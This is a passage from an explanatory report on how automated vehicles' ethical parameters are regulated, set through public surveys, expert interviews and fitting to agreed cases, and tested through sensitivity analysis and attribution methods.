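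GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to remove "collision" from the accompanying guidance's examples of a failure to meet the requirements, because a car cannot avoid some collisions, such as one with a person who suddenly appears in front of it. That reasoning is correct, but a regulator would still need to see such crashes to check whether a lower speed would have prevented them.

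The forum put the rules into two texts, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but No. 185 is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

The European Union already has binding rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The absence of unreasonable risk therefore means a positive risk balance, or at least one that is not negative. Because the definition refers to the overall level, it seems to let a gain in safety for passengers offset a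 loss for pedestrians. In its comments on a draft, the European Transport Safety Council objected that matching the existing accident record would only continue the status quo. It asked for a stricter level based on recent data for the same area and service.

The EU does demand zero collisions for one use, automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap of 1,500 registrations a year for cars that park themselves. In return, it requires the parking system to avoid *all* collisions with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel. It also limits speed to 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to set a maximum that suits the car park. A car at 30 km/h still needs 6 m to stop, so the manufacturer will have to choose a much lower speed where someone could step out from behind a pillar. The rule is workable in a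 car park because the lost time hardly matters there, but it would not be workable on a city street.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer overall. Koopman and Widen describe the general British approach to risk as "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, a manufacturer whose car is twice as safe as a human driver may still have to add a cheap sensor that would make the car even safer.

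American law does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it later finds an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA applies this test mainly to particular features, such as how a car treats stop signs, and that banning a whole vehicle for its overall crash rate would be a dramatic change. The United States supported the global rules, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the US representative said in January 2026 that the country would publish the draft for public comment, which does not bind anyone. Until the country adopts such a rule, an American manufacturer can set its own maximum acceptable risk and learn only after a series of crashes whether NHTSA considers it unreasonable.

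## Finding values for the parameters and testing them

Most published planners don't fix the values of their most contested parameters. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, give weights to average risk, equality and worst harm, but their formula works with any values. A designer could look for values by surveying the public, interviewing experts, or working backwards from cases where people agree on what the car should do. Setting values is harder for a car that drives with one large neural network, because it has no such weights.

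### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors chose which of two groups a driverless car would kill in an unavoidable crash. The groups differed in size, age, sex, fitness, social status and other features, and some included animals. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries.

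These answers are of little use for setting a planner's weights. Every option involved certain death, so visitors never had to compare a 60% chance of a broken leg with a 5% chance of death, as a planner constantly does. Visitors also chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country's population. Several of the features are personal traits that German law forbids using in a car's decisions when lives are at stake. Evans and colleagues add that the experiment arguably measured how popular different kinds of people are, which they don't want a valence to reflect.

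### A survey about risk

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans about ordinary traffic instead. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it to any of 99 positions. Moving it closer to either road user raised the chance of hitting them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision. The 29 situations differed in how many people were in the other vehicles, whether one road user was a cyclist, and whether the participant was riding in the self-driving car.

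People generally moved the car away from the fuller vehicle, although this made a collision more likely overall. According to the paper's regression, with five people on one side and one on the other, they left the fuller vehicle about nine positions more room than when each side had one person. Participants who imagined themselves in the self-driving car left the fuller vehicle about eight positions more room, even though this raised their own risk. Most of them probably knew this, since 50 of 57 people in a follow-up correctly picked the middle as the safest place for the passenger.

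This differs from the "social dilemma", in which people wanted to ride in cars that protected them regardless of the harm to others. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they have a chance of surviving, like someone who enters a burning building to save a child. That is plausible, but people also take no risk when they give altruistic answers in a questionnaire.

To convert a shift of nine positions into a weight, a designer has to know how steeply the participants thought the risk fell with distance. If the chance of hitting a vehicle halved with every eight positions of extra distance, an empty car that minimised expected deaths would drive about nine positions off centre, as the participants chose. If the chance halved only every 20 positions, the same car would move 23 positions, and the participants would have given numbers much less weight than the smallest-total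 rule does.

The sample also became less representative. Only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both control questions correctly and could finish the survey. When the self-driving car was empty, participants who solved a tricky arithmetic problem gave the fuller vehicle more room than other participants did. Excluding people who misunderstood the task may have made the public look more concerned with the number of people in each vehicle than it is.

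Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one occupant. The difference could be due to chance when the vehicle on the other side also carried one person, but probably not when it carried four or five. Every collision was fatal for everyone, so the extra room cannot reflect a cyclist's fragility. Krügel and Uhl think the extra room could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others, which is also Geisslinger's argument for protecting them.

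### Turning answers into weights

Geisslinger designed an online survey for his thesis that produces weights directly. It leaves out cars and asks nine questions about two people who face different risks. Participants judge from outside, without being either person, which is meant to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance. One question offers these options:

| | Risk to person 1 | Risk to person 2 | Average risk | Gap | Worst harm |
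|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 70% × 0.4 = 0.28 | 20% × 1.0 = 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Both options have the same average risk, but option A is worse by 0.4 on equality and better by 0.4 on worst harm. Anyone who chooses A must therefore give worst harm more weight than equality, and anyone who chooses B must do the opposite. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. After nine answers, a program searches for the combination that fits them best.

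Geisslinger excluded any of the 273 participants who answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247. He used their averages as the weights in his simulations: 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights explained all nine answers. Random answers could be explained this way only about 7% of the time, so the three principles seem to describe fairly well how these people judged risk.

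Participants' weights differed widely, though, with the weight on worst harm ranging over about 85 percentage points. Participants were also divided on a question that set average risk against worst harm. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of such views is a compromise rather than a consensus. He suggests that future surveys ask people whether they could accept a given setting, even if it is not their favourite. His participants came largely through LinkedIn and a journal article, and most were men in their twenties, so their average is weak evidence of what society as a whole thinks.

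The survey's weights also change meaning when a designer puts them into the planner. The survey question uses the worst harm unchanged, while the planner raises it to the power γ. With γ at 6, the difference between harms of 0.6 and 1.0 grows from 0.4 to 0.95. Choosing option A would then show only that the weight on worst harm is more than 42% of the weight on equality. A survey meant to set the planner's weights should use the planner's value of γ.

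The survey didn't cover the responsibility factor. For that, Geisslinger sketches a question with five options, which gradually shift risk to the car from a pedestrian crossing on red.

### Interviews with experts

Experts can point out considerations that a survey's designers would miss. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked open questions about which factors should guide a car's manoeuvres, then showed a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist. The passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking.

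The answers produced 13 categories of reasons, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort, fairness and public acceptance. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clear majority recommended overtaking the cyclist, even though it was illegal.

Interviews like these help a designer decide which terms belong in the cost function and which should come first. They don't supply numbers, and "safety first" doesn't specify how much extra risk would justify waiting. The researchers found the experts through their own networks and referrals, so a majority among 18 of them is weak evidence of what the profession thinks and even weaker evidence of what cyclists would accept.

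In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) scored four trajectories in a similar case from the viewpoints of a policymaker who cares about the law, a driver who cares about time, and a cyclist who cares about safety and comfort. With equal weights, passing the cyclist with the smallest gap scored highest, and staying behind scored lowest.

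Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the researchers built the scores. A wider pass takes the car further over the line, which lowers the policymaker's score, and a long wait lowers both the driver's and the cyclist's. If the researchers had penalised close passes more heavily, another trajectory could have won with the same weights. They also found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winner. They multiply the scores by a factor that falls as the weights become less equal, to stop designers from ignoring anyone. However, for any given set of weights, that factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it cannot change which one wins.

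### Fitting weights to agreed cases

People often agree more easily on what a car should do in a particular case than on a number, so a designer can look for weights that produce the agreed results. In the earlier case of the pedestrian who crosses on red, the total expected harm is 0.42 for braking and 0.37 for swerving right into the cycle lane, of which the cyclist bears 0.30.

If a panel agrees that the car should brake, harm to the cyclist needs a weight above about 1.17, because 0.07 + 0.30 × 1.17 is about 0.42. If the panel also agrees that the car should swerve when the cyclist's expected harm is only 0.10, the weight must be below 3.5. Any value between 1.17 and 3.5 satisfies both judgments, and more cases would narrow the range. If no value satisfies all of them, the panel has contradicted itself or the formula leaves out something the panel cares about. The designer should set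 some cases aside for testing, because weights that fit 20 cases may still give an unacceptable result on the next one.

A planner also has ordinary parameters, such as the reward for making progress, which a program can estimate from recordings of traffic. Evans and colleagues propose fitting the ethical weights first, on selected dilemma cases, and the ordinary parameters afterwards. Standards could specify which kinds of collision the fitted weights should allow or forbid on each type of road. Evans and colleagues would set the valences separately, according to what the public finds acceptable.

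The order matters because a planner's choices depend on the relative sizes of its weights. Suppose passing close to a cyclist loses 2 points for the danger and earns 1 for the time saved, so the car waits. If training on recordings of hurried drivers then raises the reward for time to 3, the car will pass, although the ethical weight hasn't changed. Fitting the ethical weights first doesn't prevent this on its own. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest alternating between fitting the two sets of parameters, so that the second fit stays within the ethical limits.

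### Planners without explicit weights

Designers can influence an end-to-end planner's priorities in training, and testers can try to infer them from what the finished planner does.

Li and Okhrin took the first approach, training their planner with an explicit penalty for risk. The penalty was close to zero most of the time, with rare spikes, so ordinary training would have taught the network little about danger. They therefore trained the network more often on moments where its predictions of reward or risk had been badly wrong. They treated all road users equally, but a designer could add weights for pedestrians and cyclists to the same penalty. Such weights are explicit only during training. The finished network may not reflect them closely, so testers still have to check how it drives.

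Training data can also contain value judgments that are easy to overlook. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes a driving model that states its decision in words, along with the position and movement of any vulnerable road user ahead. To label which decisions were acceptable in a recorded scene, its developers keep the human driver's path and replay it at different speeds. They ignore collisions with a vehicle following behind, because a recorded vehicle cannot react when the car slows down. This is a sensible technical choice, but the labels therefore leave out the danger of braking in front of a motorcyclist.

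Testers can at least compare the model's stated decision with the car's movements. If the model reports a cyclist crossing 12 m ahead and the car then keeps its speed, something is wrong. But the model's basic decisions are to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, so testers can't tell from them whose risk the model allowed to rise.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues suggest working backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that could have produced it. In the red-light example, a car that brakes may give the cyclist's harm a weight above 1.17, or the pedestrian's a weight below 0.86, or it may simply favour braking. Testers can learn more by changing the case until the car chooses a different manoeuvre. Suppose they gradually lower the cyclist's expected harm, and the car starts to swerve when it reaches 0.20. If everyone else's harm has a weight of 1, the implied weight on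 hers is 0.35 ÷ 0.20, or 1.75. This assumes that the car estimates the risks as the testers do and does not separately favour braking.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, remove one detected object at a time from a planner's internal picture of the scene and measure how much the planned path changes. They compare that influence with a calculation of whether the object could physically matter, given its position, speed and type. The two could differ if, for example, a planner trained by imitation had learned to slow down near a certain kind of building because human drivers in the recordings happened to do so.

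In one widely used planner, relevant objects influenced the planned path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average, but in some scenes an irrelevant object shifted the path as much as a relevant one. Removing the influence of irrelevant objects changed the planner's scores on standard tests by less than 0.1 m. Those tests compare the planned path with the one a human drove, without letting the planner drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that such tests are not sufficient evidence of competence.

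The same technique could help show how strongly a planner responds to different kinds of people. Testers could put a pedestrian, then a cyclist, then a wheelchair user in the same place, and compare how much the plan changes when each is removed. A larger change would not prove that the planner gives that person more moral weight, because it might just predict that the person will move faster. The method also requires a planner that represents objects separately, which a network that turns images directly into steering commands may not do.

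Some newer driving models can explain themselves in ordinary language, so one could ask them about their values. *CARE-Drive* tests whether reasons affect a model's decisions or only appear in its explanations. The researchers gave versions of GPT-4.1, now an old model, the scene with the cyclist and the double yellow lines, with and without the experts' 13 categories of reasons. They ran each configuration 30 times, then varied conditions such as the time until an oncoming car would arrive. The reasons moved the model's decisions significantly towards the experts' recommendation, but the model responded more to some conditions than to others.

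Part of that agreement came from selection, because the researchers first chose the model and prompting method that agreed with the experts most often. Varying the conditions is the more informative part of the test. Testers also need to use images, since *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that visual input can disturb a model's moral decisions. A model that answers a written questionnaire well may still decide differently when given images of the street.

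### Stating values together with operating conditions

Makers of automated vehicles already specify the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as road type, weather and speed, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding value priorities to this domain. Each "value-aligned" domain lists the goals that the vehicle may trade against one another, their order of importance, and the conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain.

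In their motorway example, the car may choose freely among lower emissions, a shorter trip and smoother traffic. It may enter this domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a trip up to 20% longer. If the car becomes 85% confident that the trip will take longer than that, it must ask the driver what to do.

This approach could make a planner's parameters easier to review. A manufacturer might declare that near a school at opening time, comfort and journey time have zero weight and the maximum acceptable risk is a tenth of its usual value. Regulators and parents could discuss that statement without reading any code. But the boundaries need to be set carefully. A car that changes its priorities at a line on the map could be more likely to make the mistake seen in Santa Monica, where the school zone had ended 40 feet before the collision.

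An unavoidable collision may be over within a second, too quickly for the vehicle to ask a person what to do. Rakow and colleagues allow for this by preparing a fallback manoeuvre for when no answer arrives in time. The designer then makes the moral decision when choosing the fallback, and still needs weights to make it.

A car that ranks values also needs an accurate description of the risks. *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an AIhub post by the same researchers, gives the example of a dog that runs in front of a car. The car can swerve towards an oncoming vehicle, hit a roadside barrier or injure the dog. The post describes the first two options as risking only material damage. A car that used this description and ranked animals above property would swerve towards the oncoming vehicle or the barrier, although either collision could injure the people inside.

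### A test procedure

Whatever the source of the numbers, testers can examine the result in the same order:

1. Fix the cases before anyone sees the results. Include ordinary traffic as well as unavoidable collisions, and favour cases where the ethical principles disagree.
2. Run the complete planner on every case, with realistic sensor errors and with other road users who react.
3. Vary each parameter separately, then vary together those that interact, such as γ and the weight on worst harm.
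4. Find the value at which the choice of manoeuvre flips, and compare it with the uncertainty in that parameter.
5. Add up the harm to each group of road users over all the cases.
6. Record each value, the reasons for it and the people who approved it.
7. After an incident, add it to the cases, revise the parameters if necessary and repeat the tests.

The red-light example shows how the fourth step works. The planner swerves right because it estimates the total harm at 0.37 for swerving and 0.42 for braking. If it has underestimated the harm from swerving by 0.06, the true total is 0.43 and it should have braked. The table lists how much each input would have to change, on its own, for braking to become the better choice.

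| Input | Value used | Choice flips at |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist when swerving | 50% | 58% |
| Harm to the cyclist if hit | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Chance of clipping the pedestrian when swerving | 10% | 20% |
| Harm to the pedestrian if the car brakes | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Weight on the cyclist's harm | 1 | 1.17 |
| Responsibility factor for the pedestrian | 0 | 0.14 |

An error of 0.06 could easily arise. If the true chance of hitting the cyclist is 60% instead of 50%, her expected harm is 0.36 instead of 0.30. Geisslinger describes a possible cause in his own planner. Its bell curves assign some probability to places that a road user could not reach, and therefore too little to the road. If a sixth of the cyclist's curve lies in such places, a calculated 50% should be 60%.

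If the errors in the two totals are independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, the planner would rank these two manoeuvres wrongly about 28% of the time. An error that affects both totals equally matters less. If all the harms are 16% too low, the corrected totals are about 0.43 and 0.49, and swerving still has the lower total. Testers should therefore concentrate on errors that affect only one of the manoeuvres. The designer could also have the car swerve only if doing so lowers the total by more than 0.06, in which case this car would brake.

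The fifth step can reveal a bias that no single case would show. Each close decision may be defensible, but the planner is biased if nearly all of them disfavor cyclists. The cause may lie outside the planner. Geisslinger notes that a car might detect under-represented groups less reliably. If the cameras miss 3% of wheelchair users and 1% of other pedestrians, wheelchair users are three times as likely to be left out of the calculation, even with equal weights. A test that gives the planner perfect information about everyone's position would not detect this.

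For the sixth step, Geisslinger considers requiring manufacturers to disclose how their software meets ethical requirements. Full disclosure would expose trade secrets, and publishing a neural network's code would explain little. Testing a car on a set of scenarios requires no access to its code, but a regulator has to decide which results are acceptable. Geisslinger found no guidance on this in the legislation he reviewed.

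After an incident, engineers may need to change something other than a weight. Rakow and colleagues describe a cyclist who complains that an automated vehicle passed too close. If the car recorded only distance and speed, the engineers may not understand the complaint. Records of the lighting, the road surface and spray from the wheels might explain it. The engineers could then improve the car's ability to recognise a cyclist's discomfort, forbid close passes, or give journey time a lower priority. After any of these changes, they should rerun all the earlier cases, since giving one cyclist more room may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic.
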